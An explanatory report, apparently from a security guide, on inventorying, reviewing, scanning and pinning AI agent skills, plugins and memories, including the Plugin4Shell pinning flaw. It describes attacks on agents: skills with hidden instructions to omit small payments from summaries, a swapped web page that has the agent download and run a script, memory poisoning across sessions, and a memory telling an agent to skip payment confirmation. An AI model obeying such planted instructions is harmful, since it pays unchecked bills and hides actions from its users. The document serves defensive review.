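The software industry already has a standard kind of inventory called a software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of a program's components and their subcomponents. If someone finds a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs to see which programs are affected. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to produce an SBOM.

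In July 2026, CISA and 17 partner organisations updated their recommended contents for software bills of materials (SBOMs). TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* reports that the new version has 17 basic fields, up from seven, and creates no legal requirement. The guidance covers AI software but adds no fields specific to it. It also lets an SBOM's author leave out files that aren't code, although the author may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. A skill that consists only of written instructions isn't code, so an SBOM could follow the guidance and still omit it.

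The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance in May on software bills of materials (SBOMs) for AI. It groups the recommended information into seven clusters: the SBOM itself, the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. None of them mentions skills, standing instructions or an agent's memories. A database of memories could count as a system component, but its individual records would not be listed. The group considered including a field for how much an AI system decides on its own, but chose not to. That field would help in judging the damage from a compromised agent.

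The two main file formats for SBOMs are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX 1.7, a formal standard under Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), can describe software, online services and machine-learning models. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* announced a successor for autumn 2026, with formal approval expected in December. Version 2.0 will be able to record which tools an agent may call, where the agent needs human approval and its observed behavior. The announcement does not mention memories. In January, SPDX (2026) released a test version of SPDX 3.1, which extends that format to services and operations.

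Researchers have proposed lists designed for agents:

- *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes one for skills, with a hash, permissions, dependencies and known flaws for each. It uses the CycloneDX format, so existing security tools can read it.
- *AgentFlow* (2026) produces a list by analysing an agent's source code. It can show how memory passes information around the program, but source code doesn't contain the notes that an agent saves later.
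- *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) would include system prompts and the memory an agent starts with. It presents the idea without any software to produce such a list.
- Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, go furthest. Their Agent-BOM is a graph that links long-term memories, skills and tools to the decisions and actions they influenced.

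Li, Zhang and colleagues rated ten ways of recording a system's contents or behaviour on six questions, such as where a risk entered and whether it persisted. Ordinary software bills of materials (SBOMs) and their AI versions gave partial help in finding where a risk entered and none in finding whether it persisted. Agent-BOM, which records an agent as a graph, got the top rating on all six questions, but the researchers who rated it had also designed it. They used it to reconstruct four staged attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, including one that planted a memory in one session and used it in another. This is good evidence that the graph can explain an attack after the fact, but not that a company could maintain one for hundreds of agents.

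Memories fit poorly into a software bill of materials (SBOM) because the producer issues an SBOM with each release, while memories appear later on the customer's machine. An agent that saved 600 memories in a year would need more than one new SBOM a day. Companies also exchange SBOMs with suppliers and customers, and memories can contain private information. It is probably simplest to list extensions in a standard format and keep memories in a separate private list, using the same identifiers in both so that a search can follow the links between them.

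### A hypothetical firm

In a made-up example, a firm has 200 staff, each with an agent that has 12 plugins, 40 skills, 9 connectors, 6 instruction files and 600 memories. That is 667 items per agent and 133,400 across the firm, not counting saved permissions and scheduled tasks.

Suppose 30 of each agent's skills and 5 of its connectors came inside plugins. A list of only the extensions that were installed or written separately would then contain 12 plugins, 10 skills and 4 connectors, or 26 of the 61 extensions.

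Nobody can give 133,400 items equal attention, so the firm sorts them into three tiers. Anthropic gives seven warning signs for skills and rates five of them as high concern: scripts, instructions to ignore safety rules or hide actions, use of connectors, network access, and passwords or keys in the files. The other two, access to files outside the skill's folder and instructions to run tools, are medium. The firm extends this to other items as follows:

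- **High:** anything that can run code, use an account or send data out, and any text about publishing, paying, deleting, granting access or skipping a confirmation.
- **Medium:** text that affects work other people rely on, such as how to calculate a price, and extensions that have only Anthropic's medium signs.
- **Low:** matters of style and convenience, where a mistake costs only a correction.

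A plugin goes in the tier of the riskiest thing inside it.

| Kind of item | Per agent | Whole firm | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugins | 12 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 800 | 0 |
| Skills | 40 | 8,000 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| Connectors | 9 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Instruction files | 6 | 1,200 | 400 | 800 | 0 |
| Memories | 600 | 120,000 | 2,400 | 21,600 | 96,000 |
| **Total** | **667** | **133,400** | **9,000** | **27,200** | **97,200** |

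Memories make up 90 percent of all items but only 27 percent of the high tier. They may still take up much of the reviewers' time, because most exist in a single copy. Colleagues tend to install the same extensions, so the firm's 12,200 copies might come down to 500 different ones, and a reviewer needs to read each of those only once. At three minutes each, reading all 120,000 memories would take 6,000 hours, more than three years of one person's work. The 2,400 in the high tier would take 120 hours, or 36 minutes per person if staff check their own.

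Software has to do the sorting, and it will make mistakes. The firm can check for them by reading a random sample of the low tier. If none of 300 randomly chosen memories belongs in a higher tier, the firm can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the low tier is misplaced, though that could still be 960 memories. The firm should also sort again whenever an agent gains a connector or a saved permission, because new access can change the tier an existing item belongs in. For example, a note about uploading builds matters little until somebody gives the agent permission to upload.

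The next table gives complete records for two of the firm's high-tier items: a plugin that the finance staff use to process invoices, and a memory that one clerk's agent has saved about a printing company called Alder Print.

| Field | Plugin | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Name and location | `invoice-helper`, on 18 finance machines | `alder-print`, in one clerk's memory folder |
| Purpose | Enter invoices and submit payments | Skip confirmation for Alder Print invoices under £500 |
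| Owner | Finance team; the accounts manager | Finance team; the clerk |
| Version | 2.3.1 | Last edited 20 July 2026 |
| Dependencies | Three skills, one hook and a connector to the accounting system | The plugin's connector; a saved permission to submit payments |
| Evaluation status | Passed on 14 September 2026 | Never reviewed |
| Content hash | 9f2c…41b7 | 07ae…d95c |
| Source | The supplier's code repository | A chat with the clerk on 3 June 2026; transcript deleted |
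| Permissions | Read the invoice folder; submit payments | None of its own |
| Date of last use | 4 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Expiry date | 14 March 2027 | 31 December 2026 |
| Derived copies | A skill that one agent adapted from the plugin's instructions | A line in the memory index; a step in a month-end skill that the agent wrote |
| Risk tier | High | High |

One record covers all 18 copies of the plugin because they are identical. A copy with a different version or hash would need its own record, in line with CISA's rule for components that appear more than once. The memory has no permissions, but its dependencies put it in the high tier because, together with the connector and the saved permission, it lets the agent pay a bill that nobody has checked. If the firm withdrew only the memory, the month-end skill could still cause the agent to skip the confirmation.

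## Reviewing extensions

In the made-up firm's inventory, the record for `invoice-helper` includes "Passed on 14 September 2026". A reviewer who passes an extension lets its publisher direct part of the agent's work, often for months.

### What approval grants

A user normally approves a skill once, after which it can read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a "consent gap" between what users think they are approving and what the skill can then do. In December 2025, researchers at Cato Networks demonstrated this gap with a skill that was advertised as a GIF maker but could also download and run ransomware.

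The size of the gap depends on the product. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that the same skill runs in an isolated environment (a sandbox) on the Claude API but with all of the user's access rights in Claude Code. Claude Code now offers isolation modes, however. It can also ask before it runs a shell command, but the prompt shows only the command that starts a script, and the script may do much more than its name suggests.

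ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024, were easier to judge than skills. Each came with a list of the calls it could make and could make no others. The author of a skill can list the permissions it needs, but the skills standard doesn't require an agent to enforce the list, so a reviewer has to work out from the files what the skill will actually use.

### A review from start to finish

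Anthropic's guide for administrators lists eight steps for reviewing a skill, alongside its seven warning signs. The table applies the steps to a fictional update, version 2.3.0 of `invoice-helper`, which the supplier released when the firm was already using an older version.

| Anthropic's step | What the firm's reviewer finds in version 2.3.0 |
|---|---|
| Read every file, including scripts and any documents the skill refers to | Three skills, two scripts and a hook |
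| Run the scripts in a sandbox and compare the results with the description | The totals for 20 invented invoices are right, but one script also contacts a currency website that the description doesn't mention |
| Look for instructions to ignore safety rules, hide actions or behave differently for certain inputs | One skill tells the agent to leave payments under £100 out of its summary |
| Search for network calls | The currency website and the accounting system |
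| Look for passwords and keys in the files | None |
| List the tools and commands it uses, and consider them together | It reads invoices, which outsiders write, and submits payments |
| Check that web addresses lead where they should | The currency address redirects to a new domain, which the supplier confirms is its own |
| Look for ways that private data could leave, including in the agent's replies | The currency request contains only a date and a currency code |

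The reviewer rejects 2.3.0 because of the hidden payments and the undeclared website. The supplier removes the instruction, corrects the description and releases 2.3.1. The reviewer then repeats all eight steps, since a corrected version can contain new mistakes.

A reviewer should read an extension's files before running it in a sandbox, because a script that behaves well there may behave differently on another day or with other data. The reviewer should read the files themselves because a registry's page about a skill contains only what the publisher chose to put there. The sandbox should contain invented data and no real credentials.

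Anthropic wrote the checklist for skills, so a plugin needs extra checks. The reviewer should read the command that each hook runs and the names and descriptions of the tools that each connector offers. The reviewer should also look for any instruction to write to the agent's memory or standing instructions. In February 2026, VirusTotal, a malware-checking service owned by Google, advised treating such an instruction as a request for permanent access, because the added text can remain after the user deletes the skill.

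Assessing permissions together is the hardest step, because an extension that is safe alone can be dangerous when combined with another. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) calls this unsafe composition. The programmer Simon Willison calls the most dangerous combination a "lethal trifecta" of private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send information out. An agent with all three may mistake part of a stranger's text for an instruction and send the private data away.

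For this step the reviewer needs the inventory of the whole agent. The reviewer marks which extensions bring in outside text, which can read private data, and which can send something or spend money, then checks whether the agent has all three kinds. This makes it unnecessary to study every pair of connectors, of which an agent with nine has 36.

`invoice-helper` has all three by itself, because a supplier's invoice is text from outside. The firm can't remove any of them without making the plugin useless, so the reviewer approves 2.3.1 on condition that a person confirms every payment. That condition already fails on one machine, where the memory about Alder Print is an instruction to skip confirmation and a saved permission lets the payment through. Reviewing the plugin's files would never reveal this. When an approval depends on a safeguard, somebody has to check each machine for memories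 and permissions that switch it off.

Anthropic also recommends that nobody review a skill they wrote. The author knows what each line is supposed to mean, so they can easily miss wording that doesn't match their intent.

### Testing when a skill activates

A skill can pass every security check and still do harm by activating at the wrong time. The model selects skills by their descriptions, so a vague description can lead it to load the wrong skill. Anthropic gives the example of a skill that activates at every mention of a spreadsheet, even if the user only wants to discuss the data.

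Anthropic recommends three to five test requests for each skill, covering cases where it should activate, cases where it shouldn't and cases that could go either way. For the payment skill in `invoice-helper`, they might be:

- "Pay the electrician's invoice" should activate it.
- "What does 'net 30' mean on an invoice?" should not.
- "Sort out the Alder Print bill" is ambiguous. The firm might decide that the agent should ask what the clerk wants.

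The tester first runs the skill with no other skills installed. This shows whether it works at all and would reveal problems such as a reference to a missing file. The tester also checks whether the agent follows the skill's instructions and whether it gets the right result, because skipping a validation step in a payment skill is a safety problem even if the final amount is correct.

The tester then runs a coexistence test by installing the new skill alongside the existing ones and repeating the tests for all of them. If an old skill stops activating, the new one's description is probably too broad. Anthropic suggests narrowing it or merging the skills that overlap. Even when skills don't overlap, a long list can cause the model to miss the right one, because the descriptions compete for its attention. The Claude API accepts at most 20 skills per request, and Anthropic advises companies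 to stop adding skills when test results get worse.

Testing a skill with five requests will catch only large faults. A skill that activates correctly 55 percent of the time would still pass all five about one time in 20. To be equally confident that a skill activates correctly at least 95 percent of the time, a tester would need 59 correct results in a row. Running that many tests is worthwhile for a skill that makes payments, but not for one that formats slides.

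Anthropic also recommends testing on every model the company uses, because a skill that works on a large model may fail on a small one. For an agent with 40 skills, testing five requests per skill on three models takes 600 runs. Software can do these overnight. A small company could limit the coexistence test to skills with similar descriptions.

### What automated scanners find

Three large studies give very different figures for how many skills are dangerous. Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills and analysed 31,132 of them after removing duplicates, very short files and skills whose source had disappeared. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security company Snyk, covers 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub, the main registry for the OpenClaw agent. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers*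 (2026) has the largest set of results for malicious skills and covers 35,878 skills that people had submitted to the service.

| Study | Date | Where the skills came from | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Collected December 2025 | Two open registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 26.1% had at least one vulnerability; 5.2% had a high-severity one |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February 2026 | ClawHub, and the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh | 13.4% had a critical issue; 76 skills (1.9%) were confirmed malicious |
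| VirusTotal | Published October 2026 | Submissions to VirusTotal | 6,637 skills (18.5%) were malicious |

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for malicious code, careless code and anything that could enable harm, because their software can't reliably tell these apart. A skill that installs a package without specifying a version counts as vulnerable. Their 5.2 percent covers patterns that strongly suggest malice, such as disguised code, but the software assigned severity by a fixed rule, and nobody judged the author's intent.

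Reviewers at Snyk checked the flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious. The scanner had flagged all 76 for malicious code and suspicious downloads, so they were among the 534 skills with a critical issue. About one in seven of those 534 skills was confirmed malicious. The other 458 may have been careless, harmless or malicious in a way the team couldn't confirm.

The share of skills reported as dangerous could also vary widely within a single collection, depending on which behaviours count. In *security in ai agent platforms*, the security company ESET found that a third of the skills it analysed communicated over the internet without any checks and 23 percent ran commands for users, but under 1 percent sent gathered data to an outside destination.

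The measured rate of malicious skills also depends on which skills are sampled. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical issues in the top 100 on skills.sh, but they did not scan the rest of that registry. They also warn against treating popularity as proof of safety, because publishers can inflate download counts. VirusTotal's sample probably contains an unusually high share of malware, since people often use the service to check files they already suspect. A few prolific publishers can also raise the rate. By early February, VirusTotal had analysed 314 skills from one ClawHub user and judged all of them malicious.

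Timing may explain some of the rest. Liu and colleagues collected their skills two months after Anthropic introduced the format, and before the first documented coordinated malware campaign, in February 2026. They also left out 7,353 skills whose source had been deleted, and registries may have removed some of those for being malicious.

None of these rates measures the chance that the next skill somebody installs will be malicious. For an open registry with little checking, Snyk's 1.9 percent is the most useful starting estimate because people confirmed each case, but it is more likely too low than too high. A skill from a known publisher should carry much less risk.

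### What scanners miss

Liu and colleagues tested their scanner on 200 skills that two security researchers had labeled by hand. The scanner found 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 137. The researchers initially disagreed about 34 of the 200, so experts could disagree about some of the scanner's apparent errors.

Suppose the made-up firm's 500 different extensions include 10 malicious ones, and a scanner makes errors at the same rates. The scanner would catch about 8, miss 2 and wrongly flag about 29 harmless extensions. A reviewer could read all 37 flagged extensions in a few days, but blocking all of them automatically would anger many colleagues and still leave two malicious extensions in use.

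False alarms can be much more common than that. *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) describes running an NVIDIA scanner on 53 skills used by the company Workloft. The scanner flagged 39 and advised against installing 15, nearly all of them official plugins from the agent's own vendor. Churchill used only the scanner's fixed rules, without a language model to judge the context. In Liu and colleagues' test, adding a language model raised the share of correct alarms from 71 to 87 percent but lowered the share of vulnerable skills found from 91 to 83 percent.

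Ordinary antivirus software is a poor substitute, because 62 percent of the malicious skills in VirusTotal's October analysis contained no malicious code and did their harm through plain-language instructions. A reviewer who checks only the scripts would also miss most of the malicious skills.

Scanners and human reviewers both miss some malicious skills. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the security firm AIR got a harmless test skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. VirusTotal found deliberately hidden instructions in only 90 of its 6,637 malicious skills, or 1.4 percent, which it calls a lower bound. In most of the others, a person who read all the files could have seen the problem, though the skill's author may have made it look routine. This is good evidence for reading the files even after a clean scan, and scanners are most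 useful for deciding what to read first.

### Anthropic's scanner and teams without it

Skills are available on every Claude plan, but Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* lists automatic scanning only for Enterprise plans. Scanning is on by default for Enterprise customers that had not chosen a setting before 2 October 2026. The scanner checks third-party skills and plugins when someone uploads or edits them, usually in one or two minutes. An extension that passes installs normally, one that gets a warning can still be used but shows a notice, and one that fails is blocked. An owner can allow a blocked version where Anthropic has made that option available, but the scanner will still check the next version.

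The scanner leaves out:

- skills and plugins that the organisation already had when it switched scanning on
- skills uploaded through the Claude API
- skills that members create with Claude
- connectors that use MCP, and any skills that arrive through them
- organisations with certain data arrangements, such as their own encryption keys, zero data retention or a HIPAA configuration for US health records.

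The scanner checks new uploads but not existing skills, so an administrator who turns it on and sees no warnings may wrongly assume that everything has passed. Uploading the old skills again should get them scanned. A skill that a developer copies straight into a Claude Code folder isn't uploaded, so it probably isn't scanned either. For skills uploaded through the API, Anthropic tells companies to rely on the review checklist and on pinning. It also cautions that a pass means only that the scan found no sign of malice, and that a well-meant skill can still do something its user didn't intend.

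The Enterprise plan has a minimum of 20 seats, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), so a small company may find it hard to justify. A company of ten would pay for twice as many seats as it has people. Novaknown argues that on the cheaper Team plan, the only control a company can enforce is turning off skill creation altogether.

Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude* describes a company library, available on Team and Enterprise plans, to which members can submit skills. An owner can require approval before publication. New versions go through the same approval, and everyone stays on the old version until the new one is approved. Direct sharing between colleagues is the weak point, because recipients get any edits the next time they use the skill, and administrators can see its name but not its files.

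A team of ten could manage with a few rules:

1. Turn off direct sharing and require approval for the library.
2. Choose one person to read each skill and another to test it. If nobody can read code, accept scripts only from a publisher the company already trusts with other software.
3. Run a separate scanner, such as Snyk's Agent Scan, and read whatever it flags. Check first whether it uploads the files, because a skill can contain private information.
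4. Stay with a short list of extensions. Ten that somebody has read are safer than 50 that nobody has.

If members can still create skills for their own use, these rules depend on their cooperation. A company that handles payments or medical records may prefer to turn off skill creation and have the owner supply every skill.

### When to review again

Extensions can get worse without any attacker. A skill may enter tax in the wrong column after the accounting system changes its form, or keep applying last year's rate. A new model may follow a loosely worded instruction more literally than the old one did. A new skill can take over requests that used to activate an older one. In each case, the affected extension's files haven't changed, so its hash will still match.

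Some changes call for only part of the review, as the table suggests.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new version | The whole checklist for high-tier extensions, and a comparison with the approved version for others |
| A new publisher or maintainer | A check of who they are and what they can change, then a full review of their first release |
| A new permission, connector or dependency | The assessment of combined permissions |
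| Another skill installed | The coexistence test |
| A new model | The tests of activation, instruction-following and results |
| Poor results or complaints | All the tests, then the files if the cause is still unclear |
| Six months for high-tier extensions, or a year for others | The whole review, starting with whether anyone still needs the extension |

A change of publisher is a reason to review an extension again, because some, like The Great Suspender, have turned hostile under a new owner. Poor results may justify retiring a skill instead of repairing it.

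A new version of an extension is risky because people tend to trust it if they trusted the old one. Badhe and colleagues describe a skill as S = (M, W, P, T, V), where M is the description, W the instructions and code, P the permissions, T the tools it may use and V its publisher, version and dependencies. An update can change the instructions and code (W) without changing the description (M). Software can easily compute P_new \ P_old, the permissions that the new version has and the old one lacked. If there are any, a person should review the update before the agent uses it. Even if there are none, the update may be unsafe, because new instructions can misuse old permissions.

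Anthropic recommends a full security review for every update, but few companies could keep that up. Researchers in Liu and colleagues' study took 15 to 30 minutes to review each skill, so a single pass through the firm's 500 extensions would take 125 to 250 hours. Reviewing four updates a year for each extension would take another 500 to 1,000 hours. It seems better to give high-tier extensions the full review, compare the rest with their approved versions and skip updates that offer nothing the firm needs. To make that comparison, the firm has to keep an exact copy of every version it approves.

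## Keeping an approved extension unchanged

A review covers the files that the reviewer read on one day. The agent runs whatever files are on the machine when a task needs them, and it uses whatever web pages and servers those files point to. `invoice-helper` passed on 14 September, but that result is useful in December only if the firm can show that the files have not changed.

### Four ways an approved extension can change

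The most common change is a new version from the same publisher. Most new versions are harmless, but an attacker who gets into the publisher's account can also release one, as happened to axios in March 2026. The software that installs updates can't distinguish a malicious release from a legitimate one.

An extension can also change because somebody else takes control of its source repository, the online folder where the publisher keeps its files. *Plugin4Shell*, which the security company AIR published in September 2026, reports the hijacking of 925 skills that people were already using. This affected 134,000 agents, though an affected agent did not necessarily run harmful code. The hijackers took over the skills' repositories, so they didn't need to persuade anyone to install anything. Both figures come from AIR, which sells a vetted marketplace for agent add-ons.

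The files can also stay the same while a web page they rely on changes. AIR's test skill, which got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, worked this way. The skill, `brand-landingpage`, was presented as a tool for building a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* describes how AIR submitted it to a repository of 156 skills that had about 36,000 stars (users' bookmarks on GitHub). The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and AIR advertised it on Instagram. The skill instructed the agent to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at a web address. That address led to the real documentation until the skill had users. AIR then substituted a page that instructed the agent to download and run a script, which collected only the user's email address.

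In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the skill's file and its GitHub submission and found no malicious line. The skill instructed the agent to treat the documentation as authoritative, install what was missing and not bother the user with the details. A legitimate skill might contain the same instructions. The only problem was that the address belonged to AIR, not Google. A reviewer who checked where each address leads, as Anthropic's checklist recommends, might have noticed this before AIR changed the page.

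AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. Nobody has confirmed that number, and The Next Web advises scepticism because AIR was launching its marketplace at the time. There is better evidence for the weakness itself, because Trail of Bits, another security company, had bypassed several of the same scanners three weeks earlier.

The same goes for remote connectors. Red Hat (2026) points out that a change on the server doesn't trigger a review or an automated test.

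Finally, somebody can copy a good skill, publish the copy, wait until people use it and then change it. A reviewer will find nothing wrong with the copy at first, because its files are the same as the original's. The axios attackers also began with a harmless package. The best defence is to find out who first published the skill and install it from that publisher.

### From a branch name to a content hash

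A pin fixes an extension to one reviewed version, and how well it does this depends on what the pin refers to. Most plugins come from repositories that use Git, which records the history of a set of files as a series of saved states called commits. The table lists pins from weakest to strongest.

| The pin names | What that is | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| A branch, such as `main` | A label that moves forward whenever the publisher adds a commit | Nothing about the contents; the agent gets whatever is newest |
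| A tag, such as `v2.3.1` | A label for one release, which the publisher can still move | The same contents for as long as the publisher leaves the tag alone |
| A commit | A 40-character code that Git computes from the files and their history | One exact set of files, if the agent checks that it received them |
| A content hash | A code computed from the downloaded file itself | That exact file, because the software rejects any other |

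Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* explains how to set each of these in Claude Code. A plugin's entry in the marketplace's catalogue can specify which branch, tag or commit Git fetches. If it gives a commit as well as a branch or tag, the commit takes precedence. If the plugin is a zip file, the entry can include its SHA-256 hash, and Claude Code refuses to install a downloaded file that doesn't match.

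A plugin's version number is a much weaker control, although Anthropic also describes it as a pin. Claude Code uses the number to decide whether an installed plugin needs updating. Suppose a publisher changes the code but leaves the number at 2.3.1, and the catalogue entry names no commit. Existing users keep the old code, while anyone who installs the plugin after the change gets the new code. Two machines could then show the same version but run different code. The content hash in the firm's inventory would reveal the difference.

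The catalogue can also change, because Claude Code can tie it to a branch or tag but not to a commit. Whoever runs the catalogue can therefore change the version a plugin is pinned to. A company that wants to control those versions itself needs its own catalogue. Administrators can then use the `strictKnownMarketplaces` setting to stop staff from adding others.

Even a good pin may leave out some of what the extension uses:

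- **Packages.** If a plugin includes a supported lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package it needs, Claude Code installs those versions or none. The plugin itself can also come from npm, and its catalogue entry may then accept a range of versions. The entry should name exactly one.
- **Generated plugins.** Claude Code can run a program on the user's machine that produces a plugin, and it runs that program again in every session to pick up changes. The version field doesn't hold such a plugin still. Administrators can block this type of source, and probably should unless a tool they trust depends on it.
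- **Web pages.** The reviewer can copy the page into the skill's folder and edit the instruction so that the agent reads the copy. The hash then covers it. This doesn't work for information that has to be current, such as exchange rates.
- **Remote connectors.** No pin covers the server, so the firm has to limit what the connector can reach.

### Plugin4Shell and the missing check

On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI handled pins. Each agent asked Git for the pinned commit but didn't check that the files it ended up with belonged to that commit. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore get an agent to install other code while the agent still reported the approved commit.

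Companies most needed the pin in this situation, when a repository had fallen into the wrong hands. A commit pin should protect them because the new owner can add commits but can't alter an old one. With this flaw, a company could review a plugin, pin it correctly and still run something nobody had read.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the short check that was missing. After fetching the files, the agent should check which commit is in the folder and stop if it isn't the pinned one. AIR argues that a marketplace can't fully fix the problem because the agent interprets the pin. That seems right, and it means users of a carefully run marketplace were exposed too.

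Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September and found the following.

| Agent | First fixed version | Evidence for the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed it to AIR on 17 June, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI's list of changes includes the check, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
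| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no sign of the check in Copilot's list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that it was retiring the product |

As of 18 September, none of the four vendors had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the public identifier companies use to track known flaws. A scanner that searches for those numbers would have missed the flaw on a machine with an old version.

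AIR describes the flaw as needing no action by the victim. Sakis (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, adds that automatic updates must be on. In April 2026, they were on by default for Anthropic's official marketplaces and off by default for all others. Many users of other marketplaces would therefore have been exposed only when they installed or updated a plugin themselves.

If an agent has no fix for the flaw, the most useful precaution is to copy each reviewed plugin into a repository that only the company can change, and install it from there. Someone who can't control the repository can't exploit the flaw. The copy also protects the company if the original repository disappears.

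A company can also run the missing check itself, using a script that hashes the plugin's files on each machine after installation and compares the result with the hash of the approved copy. Claude Code adds the plugin's packages to the same folder, so the script should hash only the plugin's own files and check the packages separately against the lockfile. The check takes little effort once the company has an inventory script, and it would catch any future flaw with the same effect.

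### Automatic updates or pins

An automatic update can deliver a security fix or a hostile version, and pinning the approved version blocks both. Waiting a few days before updating helps against attacks that somebody discovers quickly, but it also delays security fixes and can still let in attacks that take longer to discover.

Plugin4Shell shows the risk of holding back updates. People who let Claude Code update itself had the fix three months before AIR described the flaw in public. A company that kept an older version and read the release notes to decide whether to update would have found no reason to install this one. The agent's own program should normally update automatically, even if its extensions don't, since the company already trusts the vendor with everything the agent does.

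In Claude Code, `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` stops updates to the program and all its plugins. To stop only plugin updates, the owner has to leave that setting unset and turn off automatic updates for each marketplace.

A company with its own catalogue can pin every entry to a reviewed commit and turn on automatic updates for that catalogue. When the publisher releases a new version, nothing changes on anyone's machine until the reviewer approves it and changes the pin. Each machine then installs the approved version the next time Claude Code starts.

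Anthropic describes two problems that can prevent this from working. First, Claude Code compares version numbers, so it skips the update if the reviewer pins a new commit but the plugin's number hasn't changed. The number inside the plugin also overrides the one in the catalogue without warning. Second, background updates of a private catalogue can't log in to its repository over HTTPS by default, and the slower method that Claude Code then tries may time out if the repository is large. In either case, the reviewer may think a fix has gone out when some or all of the machines still have the flaw, so the firm should scan them after every important update.

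Pinning an extension also means the firm doesn't get a publisher's security fix until someone notices it. Some publishers fix flaws quietly, as Anthropic did here, so someone should check for new versions of pinned extensions at least once a month.

The made-up firm could use these rules for the three tiers in its inventory:

| Tier | Ordinary update | Security fix |
|---|---|---|
| High | Stay pinned until the new version passes a full review | Review it the same day, and stop using the affected feature until it is installed |
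| Medium | Stay pinned, and read the differences once a month | Read the differences within two working days |
| Low | After a week, let a script move the pin if the new version is still plain text with no warning signs | Let the script move the pin at once, with the same check |

The check in the low tier matters because an update can move an extension into a higher tier. For example, a skill that sets the style of meeting notes is harmless until a new version adds a script, and the software should hold that update for a person to read. The deadlines are a starting point, and a firm with one part-time reviewer may have to relax them for the medium tier. Such a firm would be better off removing some high-tier extensions than reviewing their security fixes late.

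Someone who uses an agent alone probably doesn't need a catalogue. They can leave automatic updates on for only the vendor's own marketplace, and update extensions from other marketplaces by hand once a month after looking at what changed.

### One update from start to finish

Suppose the supplier of `invoice-helper` releases version 2.4.0. It fixes a flaw in a PDF-reading package and adds a skill that emails suppliers about missing invoices. The fix is urgent, because a specially made PDF could run code on a finance machine and anyone can send the firm an invoice. Until the firm has dealt with the flaw, the finance staff enter PDF invoices by hand.

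The firm kept an exact copy of 2.3.1, so the reviewer can compare the two versions file by file. The three existing skills, both scripts and the hook are identical. The lockfile lists a newer version of the PDF package. The new skill needs permission to send email, which 2.3.1 didn't have. The reviewer doesn't want the fix to wait while the firm decides about the email feature, so they ask the supplier for the fix alone. The next day the supplier releases 2.3.2, which differs from 2.3.1 only in the PDF package version and its own version number.

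If the supplier had refused, the firm could have made the same small change in its own copy. It would then have had to maintain that copy until it moved to a later version.

**The renewed review.** `invoice-helper` is in the high tier, so the reviewer repeats the whole checklist. This takes much less time than before because the comparison has already shown that almost every file is the same. The reviewer confirms that the new package comes from its usual maintainers, then runs the scripts on the 20 invented invoices again.

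Claude Code also has a command, `claude plugin eval`, that runs saved test requests several times and scores the results. Anthropic designed it to compare an agent with the plugin to one without it. The reviewer wants to compare two versions, so they run the command on 2.3.1 and again on 2.3.2.

A staged release gives a new version to a few users before everyone else. Anthropic suggests using two catalogues, one for stable versions and one for the latest. The firm has already assigned two of the 18 finance machines to the latest catalogue. It used a settings file on each machine because settings from Anthropic's admin console apply to the whole organisation. The reviewer copies version 2.3.2 into the firm's own repository and pins it in the latest catalogue.

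The two machines use it for two days, processing 160 invoices if each handles 40 a day. A fault that affects one invoice in 100 would have about an 80 percent chance of appearing at least once, since 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.80. Rarer faults would probably get through, and so would malicious code that waits a month before acting. The trial tests for accidental faults, so the firm still depends on the review to find anything deliberate.

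The other 16 machines still run the flawed version, so their users keep entering PDF invoices by hand for those two days. If that were impractical, the firm could reasonably skip the trial for such a small change and release the fix to everyone at once.

When the trial ends without problems, the reviewer pins 2.3.2 in the stable catalogue and asks the finance staff to restart Claude Code. An open session keeps running the old version's hooks and connectors until the user reloads the plugins.

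The firm keeps its own copy of the previous version, 2.3.1, with the hash and the review notes. Claude Code keeps the old version's folder for only about 14 days after an update, and the plugin's month-end skill may first run three weeks after the update. If 2.3.2 turns out to have a serious fault, the reviewer can change the pin back to 2.3.1. Claude Code should then install the older version, because it updates whenever the catalogue's version number differs from the installed one.

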